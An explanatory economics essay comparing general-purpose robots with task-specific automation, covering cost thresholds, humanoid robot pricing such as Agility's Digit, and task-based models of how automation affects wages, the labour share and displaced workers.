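# General-purpose robots and task-specific automation: effects on workers and who receives the gains

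## Two kinds of machine and the terms needed to compare them

Robots are programmable machines that move about or handle things with some independence from a human operator. Most robots today do one job in a place built around that job. A welding arm on a car line, for example, makes the same joint on every car body. Several companies are trying to build a robot that could weld the joint, carry parts to the line, sweep the floor at the end of the shift and start work in another building the next morning. Both kinds of machine replace human effort, but they may differ a good deal in how they affect jobs and pay, and in who receives the money they save.

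Task-specific automation is a machine or program built or set up for one task or a small fixed set of tasks. Examples include welding arms, supermarket self-checkouts and payroll programs. A general-purpose robot can switch between many different physical tasks without being rebuilt or extensively reprogrammed. A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape, but it isn't necessarily general-purpose. If it only stacks boxes of one size, it is task-specific. A general-purpose robot also doesn't need a human shape, and could be a wheeled base with two arms.

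A robot is often tied to one task more by its set-up than by its hardware. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for robotics terms, defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", so even the welding arm could in principle do other work. To put the arm to work, its owner adds a tool at the wrist (a gripper, a spray gun, a welding gun), any sensors the job needs, and a task program. These fit the arm to that job, and the owner has to pay for new ones if it is to do something else. Switching a general-purpose robot to another task would cost little, so the two kinds of machine differ in their degree of versatility.

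Much of the hope for cheap switching between jobs depends on the robot foundation model, a large model trained on many tasks and machines so that it can attempt a new job from an instruction or a few demonstrations. A fixed program contains only the steps a programmer wrote in advance for one job. In a related approach, a general language model uses the robot as a tool, as it might use a calculator or a web browser. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) expects many tests of this approach.

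Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for a technology used across most of the economy, such as electricity. In Allwork.Space's interview *Anthropic's top economist explains what AI's rapid skills growth means* (2026), Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic applies the term to AI because, he says, it will affect every sector and almost every job to some extent. Electricity reached every industry, but largely inside machines that each do one thing, such as drills, lifts and washing machines. A robot, by contrast, is called general-purpose because one machine can do a wide range of work, even if only a handful of such robots exist.

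### Why versatility matters to the worker

The central argument is that versatility makes a machine valuable for the same reason that it threatens the worker. When the welding order runs out, the owner of a versatile robot can use it to carry parts and keep earning money from it. A welder who loses work to a welding arm likewise moves to carrying, inspecting or repairing, or to another trade. The arm can't do that other work, but a versatile machine might, and then the worker loses the fallback along with the original task.

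American farming in the nineteenth century shows how much the fallback can matter. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe how horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual labour while workers' share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870. Farming then made up a third of the economy. Demand for labour still rose nationwide, because activity shifted to industry, which used far more labour for each dollar of output and was creating new jobs for people. Reapers could only cut grain, so they couldn't take over work such as minding a cotton mill or keeping accounts.

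The review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) contrasts industrial robots, which affect the roughly 7.5 per cent of workers in manufacturing, with legged robots, which could enter services, where some developed economies employ about 80 per cent of their workforce. This comparison describes potential, because legged robots also need to be able to do the work once they reach it. A robot doing a hotel housekeeper's job, for example, must be able to make beds as well as climb stairs.

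Forecasts about AI often treat physical work as a refuge for displaced workers, with little discussion of that work. In the scenarios of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, programmers and call-centre staff who lose work to AI may have to become electricians or nurses, and pay outside knowledge work rises. Anthropic acknowledges that the model leaves out "hyper-capable robots". Jutarnji list's *Pripremite se, stižu roboti. Sve će se promijeniti* (2026), a Croatian translation of an article from The Economist, argues that no discussion of AI's economic effects is complete unless general-purpose robots have an important place in it.

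The argument's weak point is that a robot able to follow the worker to the next task will do so only if it is also cheap enough there. Lower costs can create more work in tasks that machines still do badly, and people may keep an advantage in tasks that nobody has thought of yet. A versatile machine can also leave workers with the better part of a job. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a fictional care home in 2036 where robots carry coffee, restock cupboards and collect laundry, and the staff finally have time to talk to the residents. The scene assumes that the home keeps its staff, but a manager could use the same robots to run it with fewer people.

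### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Whether the care home keeps its staff depends partly on how much of each job the robots can do. Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's example is a nurse, who checks on patients, draws blood, sorts incoming cases by urgency, records vital signs and orders supplies. Software may take over the ordering and much of the recording, but it can't bathe a patient. The job continues with a different mix of tasks, and the nurse may get more done.

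A narrow machine usually removes one or two tasks from such a bundle, and the employer still needs a person for the rest. A robot with a camera and AI can weld, for example. But also automating the work around the weld (moving large parts, climbing ladders, checking quality) would cost about five times as much as a person, according to 최 (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a South Korean news report on research by Anthropic. A general-purpose robot would matter to the welder mainly if it made those tasks cheap to automate.

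A machine can displace people without copying everything they do. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) point out in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, the standard account of which tasks computers took over, that cash machines replaced many of the bank teller's functions although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. They call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, which has little to do with whether people find it dull. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine in this sense, but driving through city traffic was not in 2003, because drivers know how to do it but cannot write down the rules.

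To test the idea, they matched American descriptions of what each occupation involves with census and survey data on who worked in it from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people spent less of their work on routine tasks, manual and mental, and more on analysis and dealing with others. The shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest, and it was small in the 1960s, before most of them had computers. It also appeared among workers with the same level of education and within single occupations, so a better-educated workforce can't be the main explanation. The evidence is correlational, but the timing and the pattern across industries fit the theory well.

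Autor and colleagues judged that computers neither strongly replaced nor strongly helped people in nonroutine manual tasks, a large category that includes cleaning a cluttered room and fixing a leak in an old house. Their formal model mostly leaves this work out, but it is exactly the work that developers of general-purpose robots want to automate. Machines can do more of it now than in 2003, partly because learning from examples has removed some of the need for written rules. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) lists driving among the jobs most open to existing robots, while nursing and general repair remain largely out of reach.

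Factories have long made up for inflexible machines by controlling the environment around them. Autor and colleagues credit Herbert Simon, an early theorist of computing and organisations, with the observation that this control can substitute for flexibility. If every part arrives in the same place at the same angle, a robot arm doesn't have to adapt. But such control costs money, and few homes, hospitals or building sites can provide it. A general-purpose robot would be more flexible and need less control over its surroundings.

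### What happens to the demand for labour

The **displacement effect** is the fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over tasks that people used to do. A supermarket that installs self-checkouts needs fewer cashier hours to serve the same number of customers.

By contrast, the **productivity effect** raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks, because automation lowers costs and so output grows. If machines make shirts cheaper, people buy more shirts, and the firm needs more designers, drivers and sales staff.

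The gain may not outweigh the loss. Suppose a machine replaces a worker who costs $20 an hour. The worker is displaced whether the machine costs $19 an hour or $2, but at $19 the employer saves only $1 an hour that could lower prices or pay for anything else. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies", with automated customer service as one example, and argue that they threaten employment and wages more than brilliant ones do. By the same reasoning, a clumsy general-purpose robot that is barely cheaper than a person could harm workers more than an excellent one. This holds only while enough tasks remain for people, because the productivity effect benefits workers through the tasks that machines don't do.

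**New tasks** are work that did not exist before and in which people have the advantage. Some nurses now monitor patients remotely, for example, which none did thirty years ago. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite their earlier finding that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. They also estimate that from 1947 to 1987 displacement cut labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year, while new tasks added 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017 displacement cut it by 0.70 per cent a year, and new tasks added 0.35 per cent. They infer these rates from changes in workers' share of each industry's income that wages and the cost of capital do not explain, so the estimates may also reflect other influences. Still, the later period suggests that new tasks do not automatically make up for lost work. The *International AI Safety Report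 2026* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI will create such tasks on a large scale. Versatile robots might also take some of the new tasks from the start, because they can learn new jobs.

The **labour share** is the fraction of national income that people receive for work rather than from owning things. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and other supplies, and pays $60 of it in wages, its labour share is 60 per cent. Anthropic puts the labour share for the United States at about 60 per cent too. The share can fall while wages rise, if total income grows faster than wages.

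The last of these terms, the **elasticity of substitution**, measures how easily one input replaces another when their relative prices change. If dishwashing machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to kitchen wages, and restaurants respond by using 0.8 per cent more machine time for each hour of human work, the elasticity is 0.8 and spending on machines falls slightly relative to wages. If they use 2 per cent more, the elasticity is 2 and spending shifts towards machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8 for capital and labour within an industry, a figure that describes the buildings, vehicles and equipment firms have owned so far. A robot able to do most of what a worker does would presumably be a closer substitute, but such robots are hardly in use, so nobody can estimate their elasticity.

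### Who can gain and who can lose

Displaced workers are those whose tasks the machine takes over. Their loss depends on what they can earn next. A national count of new jobs is a poor measure of that if the jobs are in another region or need years of training.

Other workers may gain or lose. A technician who maintains robots may earn more, while a cleaner whose job doesn't involve robots may earn less if displaced factory workers apply for cleaning jobs. Marciniak (2026) describes this kind of pressure on pay in services in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*.

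Buyers of goods gain if competition forces firms to lower prices when their costs fall. Owners gain if it doesn't, or if demand for their property rises. They include people who own robots or shares in the firms that make or use them, and people who own scarce factors, which are inputs whose supply can't be increased quickly, such as land, minerals and energy sites. If robots became cheap and plentiful, a good part of the gain could go to landowners. These groups overlap, since a displaced welder, for example, also buys cars and may own a few shares through a pension.

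### The available evidence

There are several kinds of evidence on these groups. Engineers and economists can use costs to estimate when a firm would buy one versatile machine instead of several narrow ones. Economists use models to work out the effects on wages and ownership under stated assumptions. Statistical studies compare places and industries that installed many industrial robots with those that installed few. Tests and early deployments show what the newer machines can do, and research on taxation and ownership covers how a society might divide the proceeds.

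Exposure is how far a job's tasks overlap with what machines can do, and it is not a forecast of job loss. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores 774 occupations and presents its results as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work, because they do not account for cost, readiness or adoption. The paper also notes that earlier measures of robotics relied on patents and installation data that reflect the industrial robots of past decades.

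Most of the evidence on robots and workers also comes from conventional machines, which made up most of the 4.66 million industrial robots in operation in 2024. Marciniak cautions against applying estimates of conventional robots' effect on American jobs and wages to other countries or to future humanoids.

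## When one versatile machine is cheaper than several specialised ones

An employer choosing between one versatile robot and several specialised machines will mostly compare costs. Each specialised machine is usually faster and more reliable at its own task, so the versatile robot has to save money in other ways.

One way a versatile robot can save money is by doing several tasks, so that it spends less time idle. A welding robot, for example, can carry parts when there are no welding orders. This works only if the tasks come at different times. In a restaurant, dirty dishes and uncleared tables pile up at the same hour, and one robot can't deal with both.

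The owner may also avoid rebuilding the workplace. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by Roland Berger, a consultancy that advises industrial companies, describes this as a main attraction of humanoids, because they fit buildings and processes designed for people.

A robot that fits many workplaces could also keep some resale value when a product line ends, which specialised robots often don't. Sanneman, Fourie and Shah interviewed robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Germany, France and Italy for *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020). A carmaker told them that once a line closes, throwing away all its robots is often cheaper than reusing them. Used humanoids may not sell for much in the next few years either. Roland Berger expects hardware designs to settle only around 2028–29, and sellers of older robots will compete with better new ones.

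A company that sells the same robot to warehouses, hospitals and farms can build it in larger numbers than a company that serves one trade, which should lower the price. Once one robot has learned to fold towels, its maker could also cheaply copy the software to every other unit, whereas each human trainee has to learn from the start. Teaching the robot still costs money. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that developers still tune robot foundation models on data from the particular task to get the best results on harder tasks.

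Moulin (2025), in *Beyond the humanoid hype*, illustrates the case for specialised machines by comparing a humanoid robot with a dishwasher. The dishwasher washes dishes faster and costs about $1,000, against $50,000 to $250,000 for a humanoid. Each extra joint, motor and sensor adds to the humanoid's price, and most of them don't help it wash dishes. But a dishwasher can't clear the table, load itself or put the plates away. If a humanoid did those jobs and left the washing to the dishwasher, it would compete with the person who does them now, not with the dishwasher.

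### How volume decides the choice

A simple model can weigh these savings against the specialised machine's better performance. Suppose a factory wants to automate n tasks. A specialised machine costs F, and fitting it into the workplace costs I, the integration cost. The factory needs one machine per task, so it pays n(F + I). A versatile machine costs G once, plus a set-up cost s for each task. It works more slowly or spoils more parts, so each unit it produces costs d more. If each task involves q units over the life of the machines, the versatile machine is cheaper when

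G + ns + dnq < n(F + I)

which means that the volume per task has to stay below a threshold:

q < (F + I − s − G/n) / d

A hypothetical factory has five tasks to automate. It could buy a specialised machine for each task at $150,000, including integration, or one versatile machine for $100,000 plus $5,000 to set it up for each task. The five specialised machines would cost $750,000 and the versatile one $125,000, a saving of $125,000 per task. But the versatile machine adds 50 cents to the cost of each unit, which would use up that saving after 250,000 units. The versatile machine is therefore cheaper only if the factory makes fewer than 250,000 units per task.

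The versatile machine also needs enough hours to do all five tasks. At the threshold of 250,000 units per task, it has to produce 1.25 million units in total, or one every 72 seconds over five years of 5,000 hours each. If the factory needs two versatile machines, the threshold drops to 210,000 units per task. If it needs five, each machine does only one task, and the threshold is 90,000.

For many tasks the real alternative is a person, who needs little set-up but costs more per unit. Suppose a unit made by hand costs 25 cents more than one from the versatile machine, and so 75 cents more than one from a specialised machine. If we ignore the costs of hiring and training, a specialised machine is cheaper than a person above 200,000 units per task, and the versatile machine is cheaper than a person above 100,000.

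| Units per task | Cheapest option without the versatile machine | Cheapest option with it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100,000 | Person | Person |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | Person | Versatile machine |
| 200,000 to 250,000 | Specialised machine | Versatile machine |
| Above 250,000 | Specialised machine | Specialised machine |

Different figures would move these boundaries. But in this model, if the versatile machine is the cheapest option at some volume, it replaces specialised machines on some runs and people on others. It replaces people on runs that are too short to justify a specialised machine.

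### Integration costs and the missing robots

The threshold depends heavily on I, the cost of integration, which is often several times the price of the robot. A large robot manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot. *Manufacturing in America* (Berger, Sanneman and colleagues, 2020) reports that American companies put the robot at about a quarter of the total cost, which makes integration three times the robot's price. Integration includes programming and the equipment around the robot, such as conveyors, cameras, a control system and a safety fence. These figures are estimates from people in the trade, not audited accounts, but they are similar. They imply that a $40,000 arm costs between $160,000 and $240,000 to buy and integrate.

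According to Automation World's *Cobots and the Rise of Lean Integrators*, traditional integration contracts rarely cost less than $250,000, which was more than most small firms could afford.

Berger and colleagues visited 44 American manufacturers between 2018 and 2020, 34 of them with fewer than 500 employees, and expected to find many robots. One Ohio car-parts supplier had 105, and its Ohio workforce had grown from 120 to 260. The other small and medium-sized firms in Ohio had bought one robot between them in five years, those in Arizona three, and those in Massachusetts one. *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (Berger and Armstrong, 2022) examines this scarcity. At a 2022 conference reported by MIT Sloan, Armstrong said that slightly less than 10 per cent of American manufacturers had industrial robots, and blamed the robots' design limits, workforce problems and the cost of integration.

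Most of the small firms make many different parts in small batches. Several owners told Berger and colleagues that they wanted a robot but never won an order large enough to justify one. A Tesla supplier would have bought a robot if Tesla had committed in advance to the quantities it later ordered. The few firms with robots used them for only one operation. Managers at an Arizona company said they had thought they could get their robot to do more than it could, and the company took almost seven years to work out which operation it could do well.

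Integration costs don't explain all of the gap. The Body Problem's *The Robots Nobody Bought* cites a survey in which 71 per cent of American firms called robots "not applicable" to their business. Many of those firms were offices and dental practices, but even among manufacturers only 8.3 per cent used robots, while 30 per cent used specialised equipment.

One family firm that Berger and colleagues visited already chooses machines by order size. Its Davenport milling machines, bought in the 1940s, make more parts with greater precision than its new computer-controlled machines, but each job takes about 20 hours to set up. The new machines often take only a few hours to set up, which makes small orders worthwhile. The owner keeps both kinds so the firm can bid for a wide range of contracts.

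The flexible machines also made the firm less dependent on the most skilled workers. The Davenports require machinists with many years of experience, while operators of the new machines can learn the job in an eight-week course and earn less. The flexible machines didn't shrink the firm's workforce, which grew from 15 to 55 in about a decade.

A versatile robot would suit such firms only if its set-up cost is low. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of research on such models in industry, still lists high system cost and a lack of common integration standards among the barriers. In the invented example, raising the cost of fixtures and programming for each new task from $5,000 to $60,000 would lower the threshold from 250,000 units to 140,000.

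### The hourly cost of a robot

Buyers often compare a robot with a worker by the hour. The hourly cost of a robot is

(depreciation + interest + maintenance + energy per year) / (hours worked per year × speed relative to a person)

Depreciation is the value the machine loses each year. Multiplying the hours it works by its speed relative to a person's gives human-equivalent hours, the time a person would need for the same work. Suppose a robot costs $12,000 a year. If it works 5,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, it does 2,500 human-equivalent hours of work at $4.80 each. If it works 2,500 hours at a third of a person's speed, it does about 833 human-equivalent hours at $14.40 each.

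The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid robot that carries plastic bins in warehouses and factories. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) lists the prices that Agility disclosed before its stock market listing. A customer can rent a Digit for about $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for deployment, or buy one for about $200,000 plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over five years, renting costs about $535,000 and buying costs about $400,000.

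*A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) calculates the hourly cost of a rented Digit. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026), written with the investor Navin Chaddha, does the same for a purchased one. Both articles assume that Digit works as fast as a person. The last column below uses half that speed.

| Arrangement | Hours a year | Cost per hour at a person's speed | Cost per hour at half speed |
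|---|---|---|---|
| Rented, one shift | 2,080 | $51 | $103 |
| Rented, two 10-hour shifts, six days a week | 6,240 | $17 | $34 |
| Bought, one shift | 2,000 | $40 | $80 |
| Bought, two shifts | 4,000 | $20 | $40 |

Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs about $30 an hour including benefits. If Digit works as fast as a person, renting it is cheaper than employing the worker once it runs about 68 hours a week, and buying it is cheaper once it runs about 2,700 hours a year. A business that runs one shift a day would save money by keeping the worker. At half that speed, Digit costs more than the worker in all four cases. Rojas points out that Agility hasn't published how many bins Digit moves in an hour, but Minevich cites JPMorgan's estimate that it takes about two humanoids to match one person. Anthropic's research on American jobs likewise found few physical tasks that robots do more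 cheaply than people.

Even these prices may be too low to last. Agility had an operating loss of $140 million in 2025 on sales of $1.8 million, so its investors may in effect be subsidising its customers. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, sees a mismatch between the $100,000 a year that early customers will pay and the $125,000 of materials that the robot's previous version needed. The comparison is a little unfair because the materials are a one-off cost and the contracts run for three years, but the fee also has to cover assembly, maintenance and research. Black expects costs to fall as production grows.

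Roland Berger's projection of about $2 an hour is far below any of these figures. According to Minevich, it covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but not the machine. Roland Berger expects an advanced humanoid to cost $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035. Spread over five years at 5,000 hours a year, a price of $25,000 would add only $1 an hour, while Digit's current price of $200,000 would add $8. The projection therefore depends mostly on much cheaper hardware, and Roland Berger estimates that critical parts such as actuators, which drive the joints, must become 50 to 90 per cent cheaper. Robotic hands must also last longer, since advanced ones now wear out in less than a year of heavy use.

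### The dispute over specialised and humanoid designs

Most people who argue about these designs have a commercial interest in them. Moulin, for example, is the chief executive of Exotec, which makes specialised warehouse robots. Moulin argues that warehouse tasks are so predictable that purpose-built machines will always be cheaper there, and cites Amazon, which bought the warehouse-robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million in 2012 and then invested further in specialised robots. Moulin thinks humanoids may suit homes and cramped spaces with uneven floors once they are much cheaper.

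In *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026), RethinkX, a think tank known for forecasting rapid technological upheaval, predicts that humanoids will lead for at least a decade. Its reasons are that buildings and tools fit the human body, robots with that body can learn from recordings of people, and people find the shape familiar. It adds that, with new software, a robot can switch from factory work to kitchen work within a day. That is a good argument for versatility, but it applies equally to a wheeled base with two arms. RethinkX accepts that wheels may already be cheaper than legs in a flat warehouse, and that specialised designs may return once AI matures.

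Garg (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* that humanoids can spare existing factories expensive infrastructure changes. Garg works for Siemens Digital Industries Software, which sells software for modernising factories.

A versatile robot does not need a human shape. Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to supply-chain managers, recommends what it calls polyfunctional robots. One with wheels and a telescopic arm could move boxes, pick cases, scan stock and do inspections, usually with less energy and fewer stoppages than a humanoid. Gartner says humanoids cost several times as much and get less done, though it gives no prices. It predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in regular production use in manufacturing and supply chains by 2028.

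Agility takes a similar position. Its co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors that "we've never set out to build a machine that looks like a person" (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Agility gave Digit birdlike legs and gripper-like hands to suit the work.

Buyers can easily assume that a humanoid robot is more versatile than it is. BCG's *How Physical AI Is Reshaping Robotics Today* (2026) warns that a human-like body suggests general-purpose capability even when the systems inside remain narrow. According to Epoch AI, the tasks that robots with general models now do commercially, such as warehouse picking, are simple ones that purpose-built systems already do well. A customer who uses a humanoid only to move bins pays for versatility but gets little from it.

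### Narrow machines run by general software

Versatility could also come from software that runs many cheap, specialised machines. A language model that uses robots as tools might direct an arm, a conveyor and a cart in one building. Many researchers thought such models were too slow, and too weak at spatial and physical reasoning, to fully control a robot. Isola thinks these limits are starting to disappear.

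General software could also make narrow machines cheaper to install. *How smaller firms can harness the potential of collaborative robots* (Brown) reports the roboticist Julie Shah's view that small firms struggle to integrate robots themselves because they lack the programming expertise. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts tried to get an off-the-shelf robot dog to perform various tasks. The team with access to Anthropic's Claude model did more, and faster, than the team that had only the internet. Two teams are not much evidence, and Anthropic sells Claude, but the result suggests that software can replace some of the expertise that small firms have to hire.

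Ready-made equipment can cut the cost further. *Time and Money*, a guide to robot prices, describes self-contained cells for common jobs such as arc welding. These cells come with the robot, tools and safety equipment, and can start making parts within days.

Suppose that, in the invented example, the specialised machine's $150,000 consists of $30,000 for hardware and $120,000 for integration, and that better software and ready-made cells cut integration to $30,000. The versatile machine is then cheaper than the specialised ones only below 70,000 units per task. A person is cheaper still at those volumes, so the factory has no reason to buy a versatile machine. The worker's job is no safer, because the specialised machine is now cheaper than a person above 80,000 units, while the versatile one was cheaper only above 100,000. Cheap specialised machines could therefore displace more people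 than a versatile robot would.

Software can't make a specialised machine do work its hardware wasn't built for, so each new task still needs another machine, space for it, and a way to move things between machines. A factory or warehouse with a few steady tasks can manage this. A versatile robot is most likely to be cheaper in a home or hospital ward, which has dozens of tasks that take a few minutes each and no room for dozens of machines. Roland Berger estimates that AI needs another five to ten years before it can handle such open-ended environments.

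## Economic models in which machines take over some tasks

Cost comparisons help predict which tasks an employer will automate, but not what happens to wages once many employers automate them. Economists often study that question with the task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo set out in *The Race Between Machine and Man* and extended in their 2019 work on new tasks. In *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024) use the model to interpret the main labour-market trends of recent decades.

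In older models, firms can gradually swap machines and workers for each other. Those models have trouble explaining the fall in the American labour share, which has dropped by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth, since the early 2000s. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, point out that such a steep fall would require machines and workers to be much easier to swap than most economists believe. In the task model, a machine can replace people completely in some tasks and not at all in others, so workers' position can worsen quickly. For example, between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which ran the American telephone network, installed mechanical switching city by city, and each city lost 50 to 80 per cent of its telephone operator jobs within a decade of installation.

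### The simplest version

Suppose that the economy's output, Y, requires a range of tasks numbered from 0 to 1, starting with those in which machines have the greatest advantage over people. Machines do every task below a threshold I and people do the rest, so automation raises I.

In the simplest version, all tasks have equal weight and each receives a fixed share of total spending. If a task becomes half as expensive, buyers use twice as much of it. People do a fraction 1 − I of the tasks, so they receive that fraction of income:

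labour share = 1 − I

Total wages are therefore (1 − I)Y, and dividing them among L workers gives the wage, w:

w = (1 − I)Y / L

Automation lowers the share of tasks done by workers, 1 − I (the displacement effect), and raises output, Y (the productivity effect). The wage rises only if output grows by a larger percentage than the workers' share of tasks shrinks.

If machines do 30 per cent of tasks and take over another 1 per cent of all tasks, while the capital stock (all the machinery, buildings and equipment in the economy) stays the same size, the labour share falls from 70 to 69 per cent. That fall by itself cuts the wage by about 1.43 per cent. For each extra 1 per cent of tasks that machines take over, this effect lowers the wage by about 1/(1 − I) per cent, where I is the fraction of tasks machines already do.

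The gain in output depends on how much the machines save. If a machine does a task for a quarter of the labour cost, the economy gets four times as much of that task for the same spending. Output in this model is a geometric average of all the tasks, so quadrupling 1 per cent of them multiplies output by 4 to the power 0.01, a rise of about 1.4 per cent. In general, automating 1 per cent of tasks raises output by about ln(labour cost / machine cost) per cent, where ln is the natural logarithm. The displaced workers raise output in the tasks they move to, and the new machines draw capital away from tasks that were already automated, but these two effects cancel out.

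Automating one more task therefore raises the wage only if

ln(labour cost of the task / machine cost of the task) > 1/(1 − I)

At I = 0.3 the right-hand side is 1.43, and the logarithm exceeds that only when labour costs more than about 4.2 times as much as the machine for the task.

### So-so machines and brilliant ones

The formula quantifies the comparison between a $19 machine and a $2 machine, each of which replaces a worker who costs $20 an hour. The table shows the effects of such machines taking over 1 per cent of tasks, starting from I = 0.3 with a fixed capital stock.

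| Machine cost per hour of human work replaced | Change in output | Change in the wage |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | +0.05% | −1.4% |
| $10 | +0.7% | −0.7% |
| $4.80 | +1.4% | about 0 |
| $2 | +2.3% | +0.9% |

All four machines displace the same number of people. The $19 machine, the "so-so" case, adds almost nothing to output. Even a machine that halves the cost of the task lowers the wage. The $2 machine raises the wage because it makes the economy so much richer that demand grows for all the work people still do. A narrow machine can therefore benefit workers in general if it is extremely productive at its one task.

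Today's versatile robots look so-so by this standard. Even at its cheapest, about $17 an hour, Agility's Digit costs 57 per cent as much as the worker it replaces. Its cost would have to fall below about $7 an hour to pass the 24 per cent test. Roland Berger's projected running cost for advanced humanoids, including the machine itself, is about $3 an hour, which would pass easily. If costs fall that far, the robots could depress wages while costs are falling and raise them later.

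Machines can also get better at tasks that people no longer do. If every machine in the example became 10 per cent more productive at its existing tasks, output and the wage would both rise by nearly 3 per cent and nobody would be displaced. One such improvement is a faster welding arm on a line with no human welders. Improvements to a versatile robot are more likely to let it do additional tasks, which would raise I.

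The test also gets harder to pass as machines take over more tasks. When machines do half of all tasks, the next machine must cost less than about 14 per cent as much as the labour it replaces. When they do 70 per cent of tasks, it must cost less than 4 per cent as much. A task-specific machine barely raises the share of tasks that machines do, but a robot that could do hundreds of tasks might raise it substantially.

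These percentages depend on spending shares staying fixed. If people spent a slightly smaller share of their money on whatever became cheaper (an elasticity of 0.8 between tasks, where fixed shares imply 1), the 24 per cent threshold would drop to about 19 per cent. Under either assumption, a machine has to be much cheaper than a person before workers as a whole gain from it in the short run.

### When the capital stock can grow

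If the capital stock is fixed, automating a task diverts machinery, or the means to build it, from other uses. Capital becomes scarcer and its owners earn a higher return, so they receive much of the gain in the examples above. The higher return also attracts investment. If people keep investing until the return falls back to its old level, capital owners earn no more per machine than before. If competition also keeps prices in line with costs, the cost saving from automation can only go to workers.

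In that case the wage changes by

ln(labour cost / machine cost) / (1 − I)

per cent for each extra 1 per cent of tasks, which is positive whenever the machine is cheaper at all. The $19 machine now raises the wage by 0.07 per cent instead of cutting it by 1.4 per cent, and the $2 machine raises it by 3.3 per cent. The labour share still falls from 70 to 69 per cent, because the larger capital stock earns a larger part of a larger income. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, simulated a more elaborate task model and likewise found that wages and the labour share can move largely independently.

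This is less reassuring if investors respond slowly. Even for the $19 machine, after a 1 per cent step in automation the capital stock has to grow by almost 5 per cent to bring the return back down. That could take years, and workers would earn less in the meantime. If robots also need scarce factors, the owners of those factors keep part of the gain permanently.

### How new tasks restore the labour share

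The labour share has risen in some decades and fallen in others, and the variety of work has grown, so people haven't crowded into a shrinking set of old jobs. Automation alone can't explain this history, because it can only raise the automation threshold I and lower the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo account for it by letting the range of tasks shift as well.

In their version the range runs from N − 1 to N. A new task is a more complex version of an old one. It enters at the top, where people have the advantage, and an old task drops out at the bottom, where machines were doing the work. The labour share becomes

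labour share = N − I

If new tasks raise N from 1 to 1.01 while the automation threshold, I, stays at 0.3, people do 71 per cent of tasks instead of 70, and the wage rises by 1.43 per cent, not counting any gain in output. If N and I rise at the same speed, the labour share stays constant however long automation continues. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the creation of new tasks kept pace with automation in the United States until about 1987 and then fell behind.

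Their full model also explains why automation and the creation of new tasks might keep pace. Firms choose whether to put their research into automating tasks or inventing new ones. When automation runs ahead, labour becomes cheap relative to machines, so firms gain less from automating the next task and more from creating work for people. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, this correction fails and firms end up automating everything.

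### Narrowness and the individual worker

All workers in the simple model are identical and earn the same wage. If a machine takes over a welder's task, the welder immediately moves to another task at the going wage. As long as machines can do only some tasks, workers as a group still have other tasks to do.

An actual welder also has skills that are worth little outside welding, a place near the top of the seniority list, and a house in a town where the car plant was the main employer. If the next job pays $20 an hour instead of $30, the welder loses a third of their pay, and a 0.9 per cent rise in the general wage makes up for almost none of that loss.

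Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), the source of the figures on lost telephone operator jobs, found that later groups of young women were about as likely to have work in cities with mechanical switching as elsewhere, because clerical and service jobs grew. But women who were already operators when their city adopted mechanical switching were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

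New tasks don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. Autor and colleagues (2026) found that people under 30 are the most likely to work in new kinds of job and people aged 55 to 64 the least likely. Workers with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to work in them than high-school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county, a large gap given that the overall share is 18.3 per cent. City dwellers are also more likely to have these jobs.

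The kinds of new jobs have changed too. Around 1950, production and clerical jobs made up more than 40 per cent of the new work done by Americans without four years of college. In recent data they make up less than a quarter, and health and personal services account for more. These service jobs typically pay less than the factory and office jobs that earlier generations moved into.

### Where new tasks come from

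An obvious objection to Acemoglu and Restrepo's model is that it assumes its optimistic conclusion. They explain why firms might look for new tasks, but not why there should always be more to find, or why people should be better at them than machines. Their historical estimates are too indirect to settle whether these assumptions hold.

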